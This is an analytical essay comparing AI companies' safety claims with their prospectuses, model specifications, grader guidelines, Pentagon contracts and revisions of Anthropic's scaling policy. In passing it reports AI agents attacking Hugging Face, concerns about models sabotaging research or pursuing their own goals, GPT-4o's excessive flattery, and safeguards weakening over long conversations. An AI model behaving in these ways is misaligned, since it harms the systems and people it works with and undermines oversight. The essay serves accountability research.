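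Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that Anthropic said its call for a slower pace was largely about future models that could fully automate AI research. This addresses Amodei's worry about self-improvement better than his worry about swarms, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to automate research to do it. It also narrows his central demand, to slow improvements in "the capabilities of AI models". This is another difference in scope, but a more suspect one, because Anthropic gave the narrower version when it had a new model to sell.

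#### Self-improvement as a danger and a business plan

itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, notes that Anthropic was already making both arguments in June. Three days after it submitted the draft prospectus, its research institute reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. The institute recommended that the world keep the option of slowing or pausing frontier development.

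By September, Amodei was writing that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Yet Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as making it the core of Anthropic's business plan and claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. This is the closest the prospectus comes to contradicting the essay. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would give up self-improvement as long as everyone else did. But on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic warned investors about the risk of failing to achieve something that Amodei had told his readers was dangerous.

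Anthropic then narrowed the gap in an amendment. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company told investors a future model might soon reach the company's threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". Anthropic admitted that it hadn't always noticed such acceleration promptly. It also said it didn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new generations safely without meaningful human oversight, and was considering changing the Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control.

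That threshold resembles the one at which Anthropic's two promises to delay take effect. Investors therefore learned that the promises might soon apply, in a document where a false statement could be very expensive. After the amendment, the remaining difference is mostly one of strength.

### What safety costs investors

According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" and so help rivals that accept fewer limits. In the September draft, it called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among safety, computing power and expensive staff. Wang and Soni found no figure for safety spending in the draft, though Anthropic had said elsewhere that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one sample week.

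In his essay, Amodei described the same trade-off as a matter of principle, writing that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". The two versions differ in strength, and an investor cannot learn from either how much profit the company would give up.

Anthropic has unusual freedom to give up some profit. It is a public benefit corporation, and it says in the filing that its directors must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Mowshowitz adds that a single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, so new shareholders can't outvote the founders over a delayed model. If Anthropic had warned new shareholders that it might withhold its best model for a year, they would also have found it hard to claim they were misled when it did.

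The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November shows why such warnings matter. Liability under Section 11 would depend on what Anthropic knew on 18 November. If it had already decided to postpone its next training run to January, the prospectus should have disclosed the decision, provided a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Anthropic would have trouble arguing that it was unimportant, because the company earns so much from its newest models. A decision made after 18 November would not have been an omission.

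### Alarming or reassuring?

The filing startled many journalists. Wang and Soni wrote that few public companies, if any, had suggested their technology might cause human extinction. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* called it a paradox that Anthropic wants to make AI safer by making it more powerful. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that AI capabilities could outpace safety.

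Mowshowitz found the same filing too reassuring. He complains on thezvi that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats aligning models as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety because it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding like a normal business.

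The journalists compared the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compared it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Both comparisons are fair. The filing's statement that AI "could" pose existential risks is mild compared with what two people at the company have said. Amodei gave a date, a mechanism and a sum of money for the internet takeover he described, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, put the chance that AI will kill humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

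Securities law explains part of this difference in strength. Anthropic would have had to defend a probability in court, and an employee's personal estimate isn't the company's. But the law rewards long, specific warnings, so it can't explain why Anthropic would be brief about the worst danger in a 93-page list. More likely, Anthropic didn't want to frighten buyers.

The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected the opposite motive, telling the BBC in September that some of the alarm coming from AI companies might be marketing ahead of their share sales. The founders' letter to investors would have been a good place for such marketing, but its warning was milder. The founders wrote that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good", Boston 25 News reports. The warnings didn't scare buyers off. The final price of $83 was above the expected range of $70 to $78, according to TheWrap's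 *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*.

### What other AI companies tell investors

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have warned shareholders about AI for years, in milder terms. Microsoft said in its 2018 annual report that flawed algorithms or biased data could damage its reputation. Alphabet warned early in 2019 that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems. In its report for 2023, Meta listed misinformation, bias and harmful content among the risks of generative AI. All three companies have large businesses besides AI, so a setback in AI would hurt their investors less than it would hurt Anthropic's.

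Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, endorsed Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right" three months after SpaceX's share sale, when he had no pending offering to put at risk.

OpenAI has also filed to go public, but TheWrap reports that it is considering a listing next year. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said that safety concerns made this an "ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, so the remark required little sacrifice. A prospectus will be a better test, because OpenAI will have to decide how much to tell investors about its promise to halt development when a model becomes Critical. It left that promise out of the framework it wrote for regulators.

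## Rules for developers, staff and the models themselves

Most people never read a prospectus or a safety framework, so they encounter a company's safety position through its chatbot's answers. Those answers depend on rules the company wrote for customers, staff and the model itself. Besides the usage policy and the behaviour specification, the company writes more detailed guidelines for the people who grade the model's answers during training. It also gives the finished model a *system prompt*, a set of instructions placed before each conversation and usually hidden from the user. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their usage policies and behaviour specifications, but companies almost always keep the graders' guidelines secret.

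### From "teen safety first" to a chatbot's answer

In December 2025, OpenAI published principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. The first, according to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), is to put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals. This public statement is firm, but it doesn't settle what ChatGPT should tell a 15-year-old who asks about dieting.

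OpenAI's usage policy turns the principle into prohibitions on customers, who may not exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. A developer who builds a homework app on OpenAI's models accepts those prohibitions but doesn't promise to put teenagers' safety ahead of the developer's other goals.

The behaviour specification is more precise. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that, under the December rules, the model should refuse to take part with teenagers in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay, dangerous activities or attempts to conceal harm, and should encourage them to involve trusted adults when there is a credible risk. In August 2026, OpenAI added that the model shouldn't call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. Before then, a general rule discouraged ChatGPT from fostering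 emotional reliance, but it may not have broken that rule by calling itself a lonely teenager's friend. Specific rules, though, always leave out some cases that the broad principle would cover.

Headlines can also mislead readers about the rules before they read them. The headline *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) would lead a parent to expect that the model won't discuss either subject. But OpenAI's December announcement described a model that takes extra care when discussing them and urges a teenager in immediate danger to contact emergency services.

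Graders then apply the rules to sample answers. If a teenager wants help with a story in which two characters kiss, a grader must decide whether this is creative writing or romantic roleplay, and the model learns from many such decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the specification leaves out some internal policy distinctions but is fully consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intends. Outsiders can't check the claim of consistency without seeing those distinctions.

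Even a well-trained model can apply the wrong rules if the user's age is misjudged. OpenAI gives users the teen version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the software recognises 90 of them but mistakes 5% of the 900 adults for teenagers. Ten teenagers then get the adult version and 45 adults get the teen one. OpenAI has said it will default to the teen version when it is unsure, which protects more teenagers but inconveniences more adults.

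OpenAI can use the system prompt to vary the model's rules according to a user's age. That works in ChatGPT, but a model running inside another company's app may have no information about the user's age, or even about whether there is a human user.

A model may not follow its rules. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that very long conversations can weaken a model's safeguards, so a test made up of single questions would miss the problem. Some failures may emerge only after a child has been harmed, which is part of what several US states allege in lawsuits against OpenAI.

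### Meta's standards for staff and contractors

Outsiders rarely see the guidelines companies give graders, but in August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products (Willison, 2025). It applied to the Meta AI assistant and to chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

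Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe children in terms of their attractiveness, but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to produce false medical information and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to Global News, which carried the Reuters report, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

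Meta's public position was very different. PC Gamer reports that a Meta representative said the company's policies prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. The representative called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had removed them, which it did only after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later, Meta announced it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions with them about self-harm. It did not comment to Reuters on the rule allowing statements that demean people for their race.

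eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reports that Meta's standards defined what was acceptable, which was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". This gives Meta some defence, because a company can reasonably set a minimum for graders that is lower than its public goals. But Meta's public position was a prohibition, and its minimum has to be at least as strict as that. A drafter may well have distinguished "romantic or sensual" talk from "sexualised" talk, but parents who heard the public promise would not have understood it that way, and Meta itself didn't try to defend the standards on those grounds.

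Meta's explanation that the examples were mistakes is hard to accept in full. The passages on children were explicit rules with examples, and three departments, including public policy, had approved the document, although a busy approver could miss a bad example in 200 pages. Senator Edward Markey called the inclusion of the rule inexplicable and pointed out that the standards used hypothetical child users even though Meta purportedly barred children from its platforms.

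In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft and final version of Meta's standards, the guidelines for evaluators and a list of the products the standards governed. The drafts might show whether someone had proposed a stricter rule that was rejected.

This is one of the clearest contradictions between a company's internal rules and its public position. But it doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots flirted with children, since a model can behave better or worse than the standards its graders used.

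### Grok's system prompt

Training a model takes weeks or months, but a company can change a system prompt in minutes, and so can an employee who gets around the company's checks. In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Two days later, xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, The Decoder (2025) reports.

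xAI said that whoever made the May change had got around its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the public could comment on every change. It also promised stronger checks on employees' edits and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

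Publishing the prompts was an improvement, and most AI companies had not published theirs. Outsiders could now compare Grok's official instructions with its behaviour and see when xAI changed them. But in July 2025, Grok made a series of antisemitic comments. Chan attributes these to another unauthorised prompt change, while xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model received a user's message. If xAI is right, people could have read the current published prompt and still missed the cause.

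A published prompt is also only a copy, and someone who secretly alters the instructions on xAI's servers won't update the version on GitHub. Chan suggests that companies could eventually use hardware that produces a signed record of the prompt a model is running, so that outsiders could check it against the public text, though this might slow the system down.

Chan also points out that the 20 August 2025 version of xAI's Risk Management Framework does not describe measures against unauthorised prompt changes. xAI may still have had such measures, because companies write these frameworks mainly about catastrophic risks. But it had promised new checks in May, and readers could not find them in its main safety document three months later.

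If xAI's explanation is true, the February and May incidents were failures of control, not hidden company policy. xAI did not name the people responsible, so outsiders have had to rely on its account. Whether or not that account is true, repeated failures within a few months are poor evidence of careful safety practice.

### Which models the rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applies to the models that power OpenAI's products, including those that developers use in their own software. OpenAI commits to a few "red-line principles" in all deployments. It makes further commitments only for its own consumer products, such as giving people easy access to trustworthy safety information. It encourages developers to follow these but doesn't require it. Someone who uses another company's chatbot therefore has fewer assurances from OpenAI than someone who uses ChatGPT, even if the same model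 powers both.

It is less clear whether the Model Spec covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. The unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face was not powering any product at the time. If a company used such models to do research, secure its computers or draft its lobbying documents, outsiders would want to know whether the models followed the public rules, because a model with different instructions could do a lot of harm, or serve the company's interests very effectively, without talking to a customer.

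Anthropic openly says that it wrote Claude's constitution for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit the document, though it doesn't name them there. In 2025, Anthropic launched the Claude Gov models for national-security customers and said they refused less often when working with classified material, so they are plausible candidates.

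Companies have good reasons for some exemptions. Safety researchers use models without the usual refusals to find out how much a model could help an attacker, and they couldn't learn this from a model that refused every dangerous question. But companies could still disclose how many exempt models exist, who can use them and what rules the models follow instead.

According to Chan, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a behaviour specification. Other companies may have unpublished ones. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must submit their specifications to the AI Office, so European regulators may be able to compare documents that are unavailable to others.

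### Exceptions for the Pentagon

Companies can exempt customers, as well as models, from some of their rules. Anthropic has said since 2024 that it may adjust its usage restrictions for certain government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. The public can therefore know that exceptions exist without knowing what a particular contract allows.

The Pentagon wanted to remove such restrictions. A directive quoted by Notebookcheck called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to accept that wording without exceptions.

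Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* describes the two exceptions the company wanted: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. After months of negotiation failed, Hegseth announced in late February 2026 that he would have Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American company.

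Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. Another official objected to letting a private company decide what the military could do. This objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board.

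But if the Pentagon had no wish to do these things, it would have given up little by promising not to. The exceptions mattered because some mass surveillance may be lawful. An agency can sometimes buy data about Americans' movements that it would need a warrant to collect itself, and AI makes it much easier to combine such data into a profile of each person. That might be allowed under a contract for any lawful use but not under Anthropic's exception.

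Anthropic gave something up by refusing, which is good evidence that it was sincere, at least about these two limits. The refusal also showed that the company would allow more than its published rules did. Its usage policy restricts weapons development, but in its statement Anthropic supports all lawful national-security uses apart from the two exceptions. A military customer could therefore expect permission for weapons work that an ordinary customer could not do. The surveillance exception also protected only Americans. Anthropic disclosed these differences in scope, but someone who had read only the usage policy would have expected much stricter limits.

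A few hours after Hegseth's announcement, he and Altman said they had agreed in principle that OpenAI would replace Anthropic. According to *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers on Astral Codex Ten, Altman claimed to have received guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Observers wondered why Hegseth would have given OpenAI the guarantees he had just refused Anthropic.

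The contract wording that OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Anthropic had wanted to set its own limit, whereas OpenAI accepted one that depended on the government's rules. OpenAI said the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limit by rewriting its policy, because the contract referred to the rules as they stood at the time. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software, which let it block some uses. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

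The Model Spec's limit on surveillance is broader than the contract's. OpenAI lists mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate in any deployment, and doesn't mention nationality, while the contract's added protection is for Americans. Someone in another country who relied on the Model Spec would expect protection that the published contract terms don't clearly provide. OpenAI could still use its safety software to refuse to help with such surveillance, but the public can't see whether it does.

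### Testing models against their makers' rules

Outsiders can't read most contracts or grading guidelines, but they can ask a model questions and compare its answers with its maker's published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It turned each company's rules into test prompts, collected answers from the company's models and used a model from the same company to judge them. The idea was that a company's models should at least satisfy its rules as judged by its own model.

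OpenAI published its own test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used short, everyday conversations, each with a note explaining what compliance would mean. In November, *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) tested models on both OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution. It included models from companies that had written neither document, to find out whether one was simply easier to follow. For each rule, it used a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule.

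| | Ahmed and colleagues | Guo and Wolfe | Rhodes and Singer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules tested | 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 225 points in OpenAI's Model Spec | 397 rules, most of them from OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications |
| Prompts | 2,360 | 596 | Four per rule |
| Judge | A model from the company under test | GPT-5 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5, with partial checks by Google and OpenAI models |
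| Main results | Own-rule compliance of 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google | Compliance from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking | On "hard" rules in its maker's document, GPT-4o failed 36% of prompts and two Claude models failed 0% and 3% |

These percentages don't directly measure broken promises. Google's low score comes from rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, and Chan notes that it's unclear whether they still apply to Google's models. GPT-5 Thinking got the highest score in OpenAI's test, but it was also the judge. The test didn't include attempts to trick the model or tasks in which it acts on its own.

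A poorly worded rule can also make good behaviour look like a failure. OpenAI's rules at the time required the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only generic advice and a disclaimer that it lacked expertise. Several models explained how to perform CPR on someone who needed it, and the judges marked them down. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose.

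Rhodes and Singer found that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard rules in OpenAI's specification. They count a rule as failed if the model breaks it on any of four prompts. A model that failed 36% of prompts at random would fail about 83% of rules, so the 70.7% figure partly reflects the method. They also call a rule "hard" if its text contains words such as "must" or "shall", so the label can cover rules much less serious than a ban on helping with weapons. They left out 88 rules that they couldn't test without asking for prohibited content, and they expect models to do best on those.

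Anthropic's "hard constraints" are a short list of things Claude must never do. *Claude's Constitution*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 15 aspects of its constitution, and that the model scored low on hard constraints compared with the other aspects. The near-perfect Claude results in the table come from different models and a much broader set of rules, so they don't contradict this finding.

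The choice of judge also makes a large difference. On the answers that all three judges scored, GPT-4o's failure rate on hard rules was 35% with the Claude judge, 22.5% with Google's and 42.5% with OpenAI's. The three judges produced mostly similar rankings of the models, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the percentages. Rhodes and Singer also found that turning a passage into a test rule tended to remove its qualifications, which makes models look less compliant than they are.

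#### Bad training or a hidden policy?

OpenAI gives four reasons why a model might fail a test even if the company isn't training it on secret rules that differ from the public ones, as a critic might suspect. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may not have caught up. Training can also teach a model something OpenAI didn't intend, and it can't cover every situation. Finally, a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers in other situations.

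The evidence supports these explanations in part. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, contrary to the Model Spec, and OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback in training. Rhodes and Singer also tested a version of GPT-4o that was sixteen months older than the rules. But age explains only some of its failures, because GPT-5.5, which came out after those rules, still failed 32% of prompts on hard rules, compared with 41% for GPT-4o on the same prompts. Two Claude models that Anthropic had not built to follow OpenAI's document failed 22% and 23%, so OpenAI could evidently have done better on its own rules.

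Every model in the study, including those from Google and Meta, complied more often with Claude's constitution than with the Model Spec. After allowing for this, Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that models followed their own maker's document better than a rival's. One possible reason for the higher compliance is that Anthropic's document leaves more to the model's judgement, and a rule that asks for good judgement is harder to break than a specific one, such as a requirement to write a single haiku. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic's approach for not explicitly specifying what Claude should do when its principles conflict.

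A hidden policy should produce a different pattern of failures from poor training. Suppose a company promises, as OpenAI does, not to optimise its chatbot for time spent on the site. Poor training would be an unlikely explanation if the chatbot followed most of its rules but kept persuading people to stay, rival models didn't, and each new version did it more. Failures look much more like an unsolved technical problem if they are scattered across many rules, also occur in other companies' models, and become rarer over time.

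A perfect score on a test based on a company's published specification can't rule out a hidden policy. Chan points out that a company is unlikely to list a secret loyalty in that specification, so the test wouldn't look for one. He proposes that companies report serious violations, publish results from real use and describe how they check compliance. He also warns that pressure to report high scores could encourage companies to write vaguer rules or leave out rules that are hard for their models to follow.

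## How published commitments are rewritten

A company that falls short of its safety policy can return to compliance by changing the policy. In 2024, Anthropic's rules required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. It finished one round three days late, and that October it lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The six-month rule may well be better, but a reader who knew only that rule would not realize that the earlier round had missed its deadline.

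Anthropic's voluntary policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Outsiders can't judge whether the company kept its commitments unless they know which wording applied at the time and why it changed.

### How to read a revision

The most reliable way to find changes in a policy is to compare the old and new texts line by line, because edits that look like tidying can matter. In October 2024, Anthropic promised to publish each new version of its policy "before any changes take effect". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to publishing it "prior to or on its effective date", so Anthropic can now announce a weaker rule on the day it starts to apply.

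The company's own change log is quicker to read but less complete. Anthropic's website has a page with every version, dated notes and, for several versions, a redline (a copy with the changes marked). In mid-2026, the page offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which had changed the most. The omission is understandable, since a redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but it makes a small change like the one to the notice rule easy to miss.

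The third thing to check is when the rule changed. A company that weakens a rule shortly before launching a product may have done so to allow the launch. But AI companies release models so often that almost any revision falls within weeks of a launch. A more useful test is whether the old rule would have delayed that launch.

Even careful readers can misjudge whether a company has changed a commitment. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the October 2024 version, a critic accused Anthropic of having treated one of its formal thresholds as a mere early warning. The critic withdrew the charge after an Anthropic researcher and another commenter went through the wording. The 2023 policy had set the threshold at success on more than half of "the tasks", without making clear whether that meant five sample tasks or every task of the same kind. A company can change how it applies a rule this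 vague without changing the text.

Outside trackers are only partly useful. In June 2026, AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still described the October 2024 version, though Anthropic had issued six more since then. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, a campaign group's list, pairs what companies say with what they do. It contrasts Sam Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later prediction that it will change the world less than people think. But it doesn't date the statements, so readers can't tell whether Altman contradicted himself or changed his mind.

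### The safety level Anthropic promised to define

Anthropic's 2023 policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company defined ASL-2 for the models it had and ASL-3 for the next level of risk, and committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It admitted that it was "building the airplane while flying it". The promise to define ASL-4 in time made the unfinished policy easier to accept, because the company would always know what precautions it had to take next.

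On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that day that the company had not kept its 2023 promise about ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which redefined "ASL" as a set of safeguards rather than a class of model. Anthropic later added that its policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching those thresholds, and that the policy didn't contain them.

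The change log supports a different defence from the spokesperson's. In version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic recorded that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because, it said, dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It committed instead to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. So Anthropic withdrew the original commitment seven weeks before it fell due, and gave a reason. However, the website's note about version 2.1, which most people would read first, mentions only the new commitment.

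By then Anthropic also knew that the promise could soon matter, because it had acknowledged when it launched its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that its next models might need ASL-3. Its stated reason for dropping the promise is sensible, but it would have been just as sensible in 2023.

### Which thieves the security rules cover

Anthropic revised the policy again on 14 May 2025, eight days before the Opus 4 launch. The ASL-3 security rules are meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Until this revision, they explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government, from the threats they covered. The new version, 2.2, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone with access to systems that process the weights, and outsiders don't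 know how many people have that access.

Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and explained its reasoning in the change log. At this level of capability, the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and they are more likely to do so by bypassing the public version's safeguards than by stealing the weights. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore add little risk. For automated research, the danger is that the model itself might sabotage the company's work, which doesn't require theft.

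The first part of this argument has a weakness, because a thief can copy stolen weights for any number of people. The argument also doesn't explain the timing. Anthropic may have discovered while preparing for the launch that it couldn't meet the old standard, or that the old wording demanded more than it had intended. The public record is consistent with both explanations.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 in the same two weeks that it narrowed one of the ASL-3 requirements. It hadn't established that the model needed the protections, but it couldn't rule that out. A company trying to avoid expense could have argued that the model fell below the threshold, so the decision is good evidence against that motive.

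### Version 3.0 and the collective-action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, instead lists precautions in two columns: those Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and those it thinks the whole industry should take.

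The columns differ most for AI that can automate research. In the industry column, a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models won't make anyone, including the most powerful states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require the RAND SL4 security standard. The developer should also guard against malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", a kind of threat Anthropic had excluded from its own ASL-3 rules a year earlier. In its own column, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, better monitoring and more testing, but doesn't guarantee the result. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously presented some of the industry recommendations as its own commitments. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

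Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so a precaution that only one takes may not reduce it. If a careful company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

The argument holds only if rivals would carry on regardless and be more careless than Anthropic, and if Anthropic does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by speeding everyone up. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". And if every company believes it is the careful one, they can all use the argument and none of them will stop. Anthropic's answer is regulation that binds everybody. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but say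 that by its own logic Anthropic should have been pushing harder for such rules.

Anthropic added the idea to its policy in stages. In 2023, it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could do so if any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, although it promised to admit how much risk AI posed and to press the US government to act. Earlier versions required strong safeguards unless rivals' behaviour justified weaker ones, but under version 3.0 Anthropic adopts the strongest safeguards only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

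#### Was the old policy about to bind?

Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, a careful company pausing while careless ones continued, had not yet arisen. But its models were getting close to one of its thresholds, the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't have this ability, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming difficult. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the obligation.

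Anthropic was already doing much of what the threshold would have required, though the change looks like moving the goalposts. When it launched the previous Opus model, it had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every significantly stronger model, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day as the announcement.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* noted that version 3.0 of the safety policy appeared on the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to relax its usage policy. The timing is probably a coincidence, because the usage policy is a separate document. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of the goals that accompany the safety policy, also dates the wording of one goal to 19 February, five days before Hegseth set the deadline.

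#### The versions since

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated research; states that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
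| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefines the threshold for automated research; gives the full Risk Reports to fewer staff; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions |

These changes go in different directions. Version 3.2 gave outsiders more power. Version 3.3 made the weapons threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. A model used to meet the threshold if it gave significant help to a moderately funded team with expert support. Now it has to be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. But the weapon now only has to threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, while the earlier text required harm far beyond that.

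The threshold for automated research has caused the most trouble. In version 3.0, a model would cross it by compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to cross it is for progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. Doubling the rate means squaring the yearly improvement, so models that normally improve ninefold in a year would have to improve 81-fold. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. Anthropic said it didn't want to count cases where AI tools merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere.

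In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after that revision, though it agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models at that date was low. Anthropic had said publicly that progress had sped up by "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold in July. With figures this close, a small change in the threshold's definition can determine whether it has been crossed.

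On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This would have been odd if the company had been rewording the threshold to avoid meeting it. The declaration also lends some support to one of Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a motive not to admit it. Under the new policy, an admission has milder consequences for the company, but it also achieves less. Zinner found the declaration only in an amended share prospectus, with no separate announcement.

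### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

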